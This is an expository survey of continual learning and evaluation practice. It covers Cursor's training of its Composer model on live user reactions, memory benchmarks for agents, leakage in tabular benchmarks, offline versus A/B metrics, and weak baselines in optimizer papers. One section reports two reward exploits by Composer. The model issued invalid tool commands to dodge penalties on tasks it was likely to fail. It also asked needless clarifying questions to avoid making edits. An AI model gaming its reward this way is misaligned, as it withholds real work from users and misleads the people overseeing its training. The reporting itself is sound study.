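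On Pandas, a larger Python library, putting summaries in the prompt worked best by far. After 15 commits, this method answered 83% of questions about new code correctly, compared with 30% without an update and 29% for the best incremental run. Its accuracy on old code fell from 42% to 31%. The 83% figure may overstate how well the summaries work. The team generated training questions from the same kind of summary, and if it wrote the test questions that way too, the prompt often contained the right file name next to a matching description.

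Extra text in the prompt adds to the cost of every request, whereas a team pays for training once per update. At 50 cents per million input tokens, the price of the coding model described below, 10,000 extra tokens cost half a cent per request. A team that makes 1,000 requests a day would pay $5 daily, probably less than the cost of staff time for a training pipeline. At a million requests a day, the extra tokens would cost $5,000 daily.

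A lookup table can handle some changes without training or a longer prompt. In Poetry, a tool for managing Python packages, many files had moved or disappeared. On 100 questions about such files, the fine-tuned model still gave an old name 78 times. The team had already built a table of old and new names from the project's history to score answers fairly. The same table could also correct the model's answers in use.

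### Training on users' reactions

Web pages and code history don't show whether a user was happy with an agent's work. Companies mostly train coding models in simulated environments, where a program can run the model's commands and check the result. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Their company, which makes the popular coding tool Cursor, trains its own model, Composer, partly on real user sessions. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and has since renamed the tool Grok Build (AlternativeTo, *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build*, 2026).

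The update works as a cycle:

1. Users work with the current version of Composer, and the tool records how they respond to its output.
2. A data pipeline turns billions of tokens from these sessions into rewards.
3. A training run adjusts all the weights to make well-rewarded behavior more likely.
4. Engineers run a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that the new version has not become worse at something.
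5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day. This speed also makes training more reliable. Each reward reflects a user's reaction to what a particular version did, and if the model has changed a lot since then, it may no longer behave that way. Old sessions therefore become less useful for training even though they are easy to store. This is a better reason to rely on fresh data than the storage limits in most continual-learning papers.

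In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response time fell 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give the test's length or number of users. The results support training on user reactions, but they can't show how much the five-hour cycle adds because the test did not include a version updated daily or weekly.

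Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward. In the first, it issued invalid tool commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the pipeline originally discarded those examples. Suppose a good result gets a reward of +1 and a bad one −1, and the model succeeds at a type of task one time in five. A real attempt then gets 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while an invalid command gets 0. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as bad results.

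In the other case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did nothing to limit them, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. The engineers noticed the decline in their monitoring data and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in live training than in simulation, where a cheating model just gets a higher score. Real users do complain when an agent stops working. But the rewards had not revealed the excess questions, so the company still depended on someone watching a separate measure. With a new version every five hours, an exploit can also grow over several releases before anyone understands it.

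Cursor retrains its model in frequent batches, starting each time from the previous weights. One version serves users while the next is in training, the new version has to pass tests, and engineers could go back to the old one. This is also continual learning in the ordinary sense, since the model keeps learning from a stream of new experience and has to retain what it could already do. Behdin and colleagues might still not count it as continual learning, because engineers set the schedule and repair the rewards.

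The fast cycle also depends on a much slower one, in which the company replaces the base model. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, the company built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, and Cursor's additional training accounted for 85% of the computing used for Composer 2.5. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total computing. What the old model learned from users will not carry over automatically, so the company will have to teach it to the new one.

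Even when a model trains on real users' tasks, the training conditions may differ from those in the product. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) points out that research training loops usually leave out parts of a production agent, such as session memory, permission checks, automatic retries and the step that shortens long conversations. It proposes training the model inside the production agent, which required adding only a special operating mode to the agent and two extra fields to each request.

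### Memory outside the weights

Most chat products now keep some written notes about their users. An agent can also keep notes on its work and read them before the next task. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tested how much agents improve from such stored experience.

The benchmark covers software engineering, databases, medical statistics, radio monitoring, sales forecasting and poker. Each domain has a sequence of 12 to 120 related problems with a pattern that an agent can discover only by working through them. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of these queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the tables and columns change, so part of what the agent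 has learned becomes wrong.

A strong model could score well on this without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start for every problem, and calculate:

gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

If a system's average score is 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, the gain is 0.15/0.60 = 25%. The best published gain, 25.4%, therefore means that experience produced about a quarter of the possible improvement, not that the score rose by 25.4%.

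The best system used the simplest approach, keeping the whole history in the prompt. The table compares this plain context with a notepad that the model edits and with two dedicated memory systems, Mem0 and ACE. Mem0 extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE maintains a playbook that it updates after every problem. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, shortens its history when it grows too long.

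| Memory | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Plain context beat the dedicated designs on most tasks. But with GPT-5.4, Mem0 had the same average gain as plain context, and it is ahead, 22.4% to 18.9%, on the revised leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page. Claude Code now matches plain context there, at 24.1%. The original figures are uncertain by several points, so the results show that ACE and the notepad added little for their cost, but they don't prove that every memory system is worse than none.

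The sequences are also short enough to favor simply keeping everything in the prompt. An agent that works on a company's code for a year will produce far more text than fits in a prompt, so the system has to select or summarize it. Benchmarks with a few dozen problems show little about how well a system would do that.

The detailed results are discouraging for coding agents. The top system improved clearly in sales forecasting and radio monitoring but hardly at all when resolving 19 successive issues in one codebase. Agents often held on to an early, mistaken belief after feedback had contradicted it, and stored notes could preserve such beliefs after the facts had changed.

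These results come from models that are no longer current. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard still listed the original 12 systems and lacked newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, that appear on the company's other leaderboards. *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) has 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best system passed 47.7% of levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. These figures are weaker evidence of learning than the gain is, because an agent may fail a level because it is too hard. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) does include the comparison with independent runs, over five sequences of 100 tasks. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) studies whether agents that carry out machine-learning experiments benefit from earlier projects.

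Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes the weights, so their benchmark has not yet shown whether an agent learns more from notes or from training. The two can also be combined. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a written hint at the point where the model had made a mistake, for example a list of the available tools after it had called one that didn't exist. The hint made the right choice more probable, and training then moved the weights towards those probabilities so that the model would make the same choice without the hint. A developer could in principle use an agent's notes as hints in the same way. But facts about one customer's code should not end up in weights that serve everyone, and training separate weights for each customer is expensive, whereas notes can stay in separate files.

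## How tests in papers differ from conditions of use

To test a method, a researcher chooses a dataset, a way to split it into training and test data, and a metric. Any of these choices can give the top score to a method that would not perform best in real use. Such a wrong ranking does more harm than scores that are too high for every method alike.

### How a random split lets a model learn from the future

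One popular dataset records the use of Washington's shared bikes hour by hour in 2011 and 2012. The task is to predict how many bikes are in use from the time and the weather. Suppose a street festival draws crowds one Saturday, and the hour from 3 p.m. falls into the test set. If a researcher shuffles the hours and puts 80% of them in the training set, as Zhu and colleagues did with their click logs, the chance that the training set contains at least one of the two neighboring hours is:

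1 − 0.2² = 96%

If the training set shows 700 bikes in use at 2 p.m. and 740 at 4 p.m., a model can guess about 720 for 3 p.m. without learning how festivals affect demand. Someone who needs the forecast on Friday won't have either number yet. Researchers call this leakage, because the model learns from information it would not have in use. A time-based split prevents it by taking all the training data from before the test period.

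Leakage helps some methods more than others. A retrieval model looks up the training rows most similar to the new one and bases its prediction partly on their labels. In the shuffled bike data, the most similar row is often the hour just before or after. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) describes a worse case in a dataset about comments on Facebook posts, where the same post appears at several points in time. With a random split, a retrieval model called TabR could find the same post in its training data, and its score improved enormously.

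A random split suits some tasks. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two people who work with the same card transactions. Alice searches past transactions for fraud that nobody has noticed yet. The cases she judges come from the same period as her labeled ones, so a random split imitates her task well, and a time-based split would make her model look worse than it is. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he needs a time-based split. A company that wants to use a medical model at a new hospital needs a grouped split, which puts all of a hospital's patients in either the training set or the test set.

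Splitting the data the wrong way can change how methods rank. *Beyond IID* compared the rankings from random and grouped splits on two datasets that called for grouped ones. Kendall's τ between the rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are reversed, was 0.49 and 0.60. At 0.49, about a quarter of all pairs of methods switch order.

### The TabReD benchmark

Rubachev and colleagues examined 100 datasets that researchers use to compare methods for tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. Eleven had data leakage, 13 were artificial or of unknown origin, and 25 were not naturally tables, such as photographs stored as rows of numbers. Among the datasets without such problems, 53 described something that may change over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed for a time-based split, so researchers often couldn't run a realistic test.

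The datasets were also simple by industrial standards. Most had fewer than 60 inputs and fewer than 100,000 rows. One popular housing dataset has eight inputs per district, all from the 1990 US census.

In response, Rubachev and colleagues built TabReD, a benchmark of eight datasets with timestamps. The first four in the table come from Kaggle competitions, and the others come from systems in use at a large technology company. Several are samples from larger datasets of up to 10.6 million rows.

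| Dataset | What the model predicts | Rows used | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sberbank Housing | Sale price of a home in Moscow | 20,000 | 387 |
| Homesite Insurance | Whether a customer buys a policy | 224,000 | 296 |
| Ecom Offers | Whether a shopper redeems a discount | 106,000 | 119 |
| HomeCredit Default | Whether a borrower fails to repay | 381,000 | 696 |
| Cooking Time | How long a restaurant needs for an order | 228,000 | 195 |
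| Delivery ETA | When a grocery order arrives | 224,000 | 225 |
| Maps Routing | Travel time by car | 192,000 | 1,026 |
| Weather | Temperature | 605,000 | 98 |

The team tested 18 methods and ranked them on each dataset. Boosted trees are collections of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the best-known programs for training them. A number embedding turns each numerical input into several learned values before the network processes it.

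| Method | Average rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Several simple networks with number embeddings, averaged | 2.4 |
| XGBoost / LightGBM / CatBoost | 2.9 / 3.1 / 3.4 |
| One simple network with number embeddings | 3.8 |
| Plain network | 5.0 |
| Retrieval models (ModernNCA / TabR) | 5.6 / 6.0 |
| Plain network with newer training recipes (two versions) | 6.0 / 6.8 |
| DCNv2 | 7.6 |
| Linear model | 8.8 |

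The retrieval models and the newer training recipes consistently beat the plain network on an older benchmark, but they lost that advantage on TabReD. Number embeddings and averaging kept their advantage there.

The average ranks don't show how close many of the results were. On Cooking Time, the worst method's error was less than 2% higher than the best method's. The order also varied between datasets. The plain network beat XGBoost by 2.5 points of AUC on Ecom Offers, and TabR came close to first place on Weather. DCNv2 did poorly, although companies have repeatedly used it in production, including for Google's ad clicks, so a method that ranks low on TabReD may still be useful in industry.

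TabReD has more inputs than older benchmarks and splits its data by time, and either difference could explain the changed ranking. To isolate the effect of the split, Rubachev and colleagues compared four methods on time-based and random splits of the same size. With random splits, XGBoost had a larger lead over the simple networks on most datasets, and TabR beat XGBoost on Weather. They suspect that XGBoost exploits leakage over time. They also tried two techniques meant to protect a network against changing data, but neither beat the plain network.

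### Later results on time-based splits

In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) identify a weakness in TabReD's own procedure. TabReD takes its validation data, the rows held back for choosing settings, from the latest period before the test. If the training data run from January to August and the validation data from September to October, a model tested in November is already two months out of date. A company can avoid much of this gap by choosing its settings first and then training on all the data up to the release.

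Cai and Ye kept the test period fixed and changed only how they split the earlier data into training and validation sets. Choosing the validation rows at random improved results by 2.17% on average over 11 methods, although it ignores the order of events. Their own scheme, which trains on data right up to the test date and takes the validation data from an earlier period, improved results by 2.18%, with much less variation from run to run.

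They argue that the missing recent data hurt retrieval models most, since these models depend on finding comparable rows. In a direct test, removing the delay improved ModernNCA by 2.19%, compared with an average of 1.62% for the three methods tested. In the wider comparison, however, the plain network gained more than either retrieval model. With the new scheme, ModernNCA ranked fifth of 11, behind the three boosted-tree programs and an ensemble of simple networks. TabReD's main result therefore held, but part of the retrieval models' poor results came from the test procedure.

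How a network receives the date also affects its results. Cai and Ye found that the raw timestamp slightly worsened results, while an encoding with daily, weekly, monthly and yearly cycles improved them by about 0.5% on average. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) also reports that most neural networks on TabReD benefit from an encoding of time.

The larger change since TabReD is the arrival of tabular foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many tables, often artificial ones. A company gives the model its own labeled rows along with the row to predict, much as a chat user might paste examples into a prompt, and the weights stay the same. The company could then keep the model current by replacing old rows with new ones instead of retraining.

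The early paper *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) found that TabPFN v2, a leading model of this type, was less accurate than XGBoost on nine datasets whose training and test data differed. The gap was larger under concept drift than when only the inputs had changed.

*Beyond IID* tested 11 models on 142 datasets, selected by hand from 1,128. Once the researchers accounted for dataset size, grouped splits still made a significant difference to how foundation models compared with tuned trees and networks, but time-based splits did not. Before that adjustment, foundation models did well on random splits and fell behind on time-based ones. Foundation models struggle with large tables, and 57% of the time-based datasets had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. Several of the researchers work at Prior Labs, which makes the foundation model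 TabPFN, so they had no incentive to find these weaknesses.

By September 2026, the gap had narrowed. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the company's new model matches the best conventional methods on time-based datasets with up to 100,000 rows. Tuned networks still lead when larger datasets are included. A foundation model is therefore a reasonable first thing to try for a bank with 50,000 past loans, but probably not for a shop with a billion clicks.

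*StreamTab* (2026) tests updating a model by replacing the rows in its context. The task is to predict which members of a network will connect next. TabPFN's weights stayed fixed, while LightGBM was retrained on the same recent examples at every refresh. TabPFN was more accurate in 35 of 39 comparisons, but both models were limited to 8,192 examples, and LightGBM might have gained more from a longer history.

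Choosing which rows to supply is again a retrieval problem. *TabDivER* (2026) points out that the most similar old rows may carry labels that no longer apply. For example, the price a similar house sold for in 2015 is a bad guide to today's price. On six of the TabReD datasets, choosing a more varied set of rows raised TabPFN v2's average AUC from 90.4% to 90.9% but lowered the average for TabICL, a competing model, from 91.9% to 91.6%.

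### Why recorded clicks favor the old system

Even a time-based split can't show how people would have reacted to products they never saw. Suppose a shop's old system showed each of 1,000 visitors one of two lamps, chosen at random, so that 900 saw lamp A and 100 saw lamp B. Lamp A got 45 clicks and lamp B got 10, so B was twice as attractive, with a click rate of 10% against 5%. But because 45 of the 55 recorded clicks were on A, a researcher who scores models by the share of recorded clicks they predict would give 82% to a model that always picks A and 18% to one that always picks B.

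If the shop recorded how likely it was to show each lamp, a researcher can correct for this. The usual method, inverse propensity scoring, gives more weight to clicks on items that the old system rarely showed:

estimated click rate = (1/n) Σ (p_new / p_old) × click

Here n is the number of visitors, p_old is the probability that the old system would show the item the visitor saw, and p_new is the same probability for the new system. For a system that always shows B, each click on B counts 1/0.1 = 10 times and clicks on A count as zero, so the estimate is 10 × 10/1,000 = 10%, which is correct. For a system that always shows A, the estimate is 45 × (1/0.9)/1,000 = 5%, which is also correct.

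The correction is noisy when the old system rarely showed an item. Three more clicks on B by chance would raise its estimate from 10% to 13%. If the old system never showed B, weighting can't help because there are no clicks to count. Public click logs also usually don't include the probabilities needed to calculate the weights.

### Which offline scores predicted sales

*Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) reports how the German online shop OTTO measured which of its offline metrics tracked what customers did. The team trained one recommendation model with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. They randomly divided users into five groups and gave each group a different balance, without having to build and run five separate models. Over two weeks in 2024, the groups saw about 26.5 million recommendations in total.

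The offline scores came from a time-based split. Recall@20 is the share of clicked products that the model had ranked among its top 20. Order density is the share of those correctly predicted clicks that led to an order. Multiplying the two gives the share of all clicks that the model predicted and that led to an order:

(predicted clicks / all clicks) × (predicted clicks with an order / predicted clicks) = predicted clicks with an order / all clicks

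| Offline score | Live result | Change in live result when the score rises 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | Clicks per recommendation shown | +0.90% |
| Order density | Orders per click | +1.26% |
| Product of the two | Units sold | +0.76% |
| Recall@20 | Orders per click | −0.20% |

All four relationships were statistically significant. Orders are much rarer than clicks, though, and the estimate for order density was imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.33% to 2.19%.

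The last row of the table shows that the choice of metric can determine which model is chosen. Selecting for Recall@20 would favor a model that attracts more clicks but turns a smaller share of them into orders. At OTTO, the extra clicks outweighed the lower order rate and the shop sold more units, but at another shop the lower order rate might outweigh the extra clicks.

The experiment varied one model along one trade-off, and it shows that OTTO can use these scores to set that trade-off. Most papers use Recall@20 to compare models of different designs, and the experiment doesn't show that the metric would rank those correctly.

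### Offline gains compared with A/B results

The travel site Booking.com published a comparison across many models in 2019, when it had about 150 in use. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a summary of the company's paper, reports that a better offline score did not necessarily bring more business. The paper calls offline performance "just a health check". Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, explains the chart behind this claim. Each point compares a new model with a successful older one, and the offline gains did not correlate with the gains in A/B tests.

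Booking.com offered several explanations. A model may already extract all the value in a prediction. It may become better at attracting clicks that don't lead to bookings. Some customers find very accurate predictions unsettling.

Another explanation is that the old and new models mostly agree. In Motohashi's example, the old model is right 80% of the time, and the new one fixes half of the old one's mistakes but makes new ones in 5% of cases. Accuracy rises to 85%, yet only 15% of customers get a different prediction. An A/B test on all customers would mostly compare identical experiences, so Booking.com recommends testing on the cases where the models disagree.

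Speed also matters, but an offline score doesn't measure it. When the company deliberately slowed its site by about 30%, it lost about 0.5% of conversions (visits that end in a booking).

The lack of correlation is weaker evidence against offline scores than it appears. A company has little reason to run an A/B test on a model with a terrible offline score, so the chart probably leaves out the models that offline testing was most useful for rejecting. The differences among the remaining models may be too small for either test to measure well.

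*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger study from Meta, covers 27 A/B experiments on a conversational assistant, with 489 comparisons between a candidate version and the version in use. In the offline test, each candidate answered 4,832 fixed prompts from real conversations, and a classifier estimated how likely the user would be to return within six hours. The A/B experiments measured engagement over seven days.

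The raw classifier score was unreliable. The team therefore also built a composite score, using a formula fitted to earlier experiments that converts offline differences into expected live ones. They then froze the formula and tested it on eight later experiments with 113 comparisons. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched a statistically significant live effect, and calculated:

F1 = 2 × correct predictions / (predictions made + significant live effects)

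The composite reached 81.1% and never predicted the wrong direction, while the raw score reached 34.3% and got the direction wrong 31 times. On an earlier set of 286 comparisons, which included data used in development, the raw score had reached 75.8% and the composite 82.9%. A metric that tracks live results in one period can evidently stop doing so in the next.

The composite was most accurate when the candidate and the current version differed clearly in capability, and less accurate when they were similar, which is when a team most needs help. Li and colleagues made the predictions before the results were in but chose their analysis afterward. Meta uses the composite to decide which candidates to try first and still relies on A/B tests for releases. Because the target was engagement, even a perfect prediction would not show whether the assistant's answers were good.

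### Automated graders and the people who use the code

Researchers often score long texts and code with an automated grader. Even when the grader agrees with human judges, its scores don't show whether users benefit. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a video service whose language-model judge agreed well with people about the quality of short explanations for recommendations. The company still ran a five-week A/B test on tens of millions of members to find out whether explanations helped. With explanations, sessions in which members found something to watch rose by 0.3%.

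Coding benchmarks mostly grade code by running tests on it. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known, has 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a patch (a proposed change to the code) and passes if the project's tests then succeed. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working.

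In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of the difference. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems without knowing who or what had written them. METR counted patches that failed the automated tests as rejected, assuming that maintainers would have rejected them too. It checked this assumption on a small sample and found only one problem in 27 where the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would have accepted.

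Maintainers don't always agree with one another or with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%, which means maintainers accept its patches half as often as the human ones.

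After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automated test scores, compared with 35 points without it. These figures imply that the models passed about 58% of the automated tests, and that maintainers would have accepted about 23% of all patches, or 33% after adjustment.

The 68% is uncertain because it is based on 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The standard 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 81%. Across that range, the gap would still be 16 to 30 points.

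Some rejected patches were merely untidy, but others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem. The faults also differed between models in ways that a pass rate does not show. GPT-5 had noticeably more trouble with code quality than Anthropic's models. The share of acceptable patches barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but in many cases where the earlier model had failed the tests, the later one produced a sound patch that needed only tidying.

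METR notes that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after a review. Better instructions might fix many of the faults, so the study doesn't establish a limit on what the models could do. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks and on old versions of their projects. METR found weak evidence that scores from maintainers were rising about 10 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. When METR looked only at the models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to about 4 points a year and was not statistically significant.

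The five models tested are also old. They came out between mid-2024 and September 2025, and the newest was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The models of December 2026 are far stronger and may write tidier code, so the 24-point gap shouldn't be applied to them. But the reason for the gap remains, because the automated tests still don't measure readability.

The tests can also mismeasure the skills they cover. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had recommended it after finding design flaws in Verified and signs that models had seen Verified's problems in training. The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision that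 200 were broken. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

The flaws push scores in different directions:

- Some tests demand one particular solution and reject others that work.
- Some task descriptions leave out requirements that the hidden tests check.
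- Some descriptions are misleading and point to the wrong behavior.
- Some tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.

Only the last flaw makes models look better than they are. The engineers found it in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%, so the agents may have been better at noticing unfair failures than undeserved passes.

The high scores themselves suggest a problem with the benchmark. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70%. A model with 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed unstated requirements or seen the original solutions in training. A difference of a few points near the top of the ranking may therefore reflect how models handle faulty tasks more than how well they program.

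### What benchmarks are good for

Live tests are expensive, and most researchers cannot run them. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) notes that an A/B test may need millions of users and several weeks to detect a small effect, and that a bad candidate annoys real customers during that time. Companies therefore use offline scores to choose which candidates to test on users. A university group usually has no users to test on, but it can download TabReD and compare a new idea with 18 methods, and another group can check the result. Even a large benchmark costs little compared with a platform's traffic. Running all of *Beyond IID*'s experiments cost about $50,000, and a reduced version needs about a fifth of the computing.

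Mistakes are also easier to find in public datasets and benchmarks. Rubachev and colleagues found leaks in other people's datasets, Cai and Ye corrected TabReD, and OpenAI inspected SWE-Bench Pro task by task. Nobody outside Booking.com can check its A/B tests in the same way.

A benchmark can rank models usefully even when its scores are misleading. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested several foundation models on three datasets in which the test data came from a different population than the training data. All of them did worse than on familiar data, by 0.003 to 0.060 on the study's measure, but models that did better on familiar data still tended to do better on unfamiliar data. On TabReD, two of the four improvements that had looked good on an older benchmark still helped, and the other two did not.

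An offline comparison can pick the better system more often than an A/B test. In *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) ran 10,000 simulated trials with two similar recommendation systems, one better than the other. An ordinary A/B test, which compares the average results of two separate groups of users, picked the wrong system in 27% of trials. Inverse propensity scoring, an offline method, picked the wrong one in 9% using recorded data from the worse system.

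This happened although the offline estimate for each system was less accurate. The choice depends only on the difference between the two estimates, A and B, and the random error in that difference is:

variance(A − B) = variance(A) + variance(B) − 2 × covariance(A, B)

In an A/B test, the two groups contain different users, so their random errors are independent and the covariance is zero. If each group's estimate has a variance of 1, the difference between them has a variance of 2. Two offline estimates might each have a variance of 4, but both come from the same records, so a run of unusually eager customers raises both. If their covariance is 3.5, the difference has a variance of 4 + 4 − 7 = 1, half that of the A/B test.

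The advantage depends on the two systems being similar and on the old one having shown, at least occasionally, everything the new one would. Konishi and colleagues use the same principle to analyze A/B tests better, not to replace them. In experiments with real video-recommendation logs, their method needed half as much A/B data as existing methods to reach the same error rate.

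## Why published methods are often more complicated than they need to be

A paper can use realistic data, a time-based split and a sensible metric and still recommend the wrong method, because its authors put more effort into their own method than into the methods they compared it with. A new method is usually an older one with an addition, such as an extra loss term or training stage. If the addition only seemed to help, everyone who adopts the method takes on extra complexity for no benefit.

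### How a useless component can appear to help

Suppose a researcher adds a component that makes no difference at all, trains 100 versions of the model with slightly different settings, and reports the best score. All 100 versions are equally good, but each score also depends on luck with the test examples, which gives the scores a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The baseline is just as good, and the researcher ran it once. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the best version's expected lead depends only on how many the researcher tried:

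| Versions tried | Expected lead over one baseline run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 × 0.4 = 0.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 × 0.4 = 1.0 point |
| 1,000 | 3.24 × 0.4 = 1.3 points |

The winner should score about the same as the baseline on a new test set, because its lead came from luck with one particular set of examples.

Better tuning, by contrast, can produce a real gain. Suppose one of the 100 versions has a better learning rate, which raises accuracy by 0.8 points. A fresh test set will confirm the gain, and users would benefit from it. But the baseline might have improved just as much with the same search, so the gain can't be credited to the new component. Checking whether the component helps requires tuning the baseline as thoroughly as the new method.

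A paper may also change several things at once, for instance by adding a component, training for longer and cleaning the data. Researchers usually check which change mattered by removing one at a time. This can mislead, because they chose the other settings with every part in place, so a part may look essential only because nobody retuned the model without it.

### Unequal tuning

Optimizers offer a clean test of unequal tuning, because researchers can exchange one for another without touching the model or the data. An optimizer is the rule that turns the calculated corrections into changes to the weights. The usual one for language models is AdamW, which updates each weight θ as follows:

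θ(new) = θ − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · θ

Here m is a running average of recent corrections to that weight, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Somebody has to choose the learning rate η and the weight decay λ, which pulls the weight towards zero.

Papers often claim that a new optimizer reaches the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. For each optimizer, the team changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and continued until no further change did. They repeated this at several model sizes and used the results to predict good settings for the largest models.

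The usual baseline, AdamW, turned out to be weak. Several papers had reused its settings from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. On a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as those reported for many rival optimizers.

Giving every optimizer the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage.

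Wen and colleagues measured each rival optimizer's speed as the amount of data AdamW needed to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the rival needed. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best rival was 1.4 times as fast on models with 0.1 billion weights, but only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the lower loss no longer led to better scores on standard language tests, where AdamW averaged 67.2% and Muon, one of the strongest rivals, averaged 67.0%. The inventors of Soap, another rival, had tuned AdamW separately for their own paper, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times was among the closest to the new study's result.

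Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, measured how much of one published gain came from tuning. Ordinary weight decay keeps its coefficient constant, while a variant for Muon lowers it along with the learning rate during training. With the same settings for both versions, the variant's error was 0.0350 bits per byte lower, equivalent to saving a third of the compute. After Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each version, the difference fell to 0.0026 bits per byte, equivalent to saving about 3%.

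The shared decay setting was too strong for both versions. At the same setting, the variant applies only 73% as much decay over a whole run as the constant version, so much of its apparent advantage came from applying an amount closer to the right one.

A simpler search, which Xin could afford at three model sizes, gave these results:

| Weights used per token | Difference at the shared setting | Difference after tuning | Share remaining |
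|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

Tuning removed about 90% of the gain at the smallest model size, but the share that remained doubled as the model grew. This was partly because the difference without tuning shrank, though the difference with tuning also rose by 43%. The trend is uncertain, especially for models thousands of times larger, because Xin ran each setting only once at the two larger sizes and some of the best settings lay outside the range tried. The whole study ran on a single modest GPU, so the cost of computing is a poor reason to leave a baseline untuned at this scale.

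In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on diffusion models, which learn to restore damaged data and can then generate text or images step by step. They gave AdamW and six other optimizers the same number of trial runs on each task, then retrained with each optimizer's best settings three times at full length.

| Task | AdamW | Best rival | Clear difference? |
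|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 1.815 | 1.807 (MARS-M) | No |
| Small molecules | 2.072 | 2.066 (Soap) | Yes, but under 0.3% |
| News sentences | 68.2 | 61.6 (Muon) | Yes |
| Photographs of faces | 6.88 | 6.32 (MARS-M) | No |

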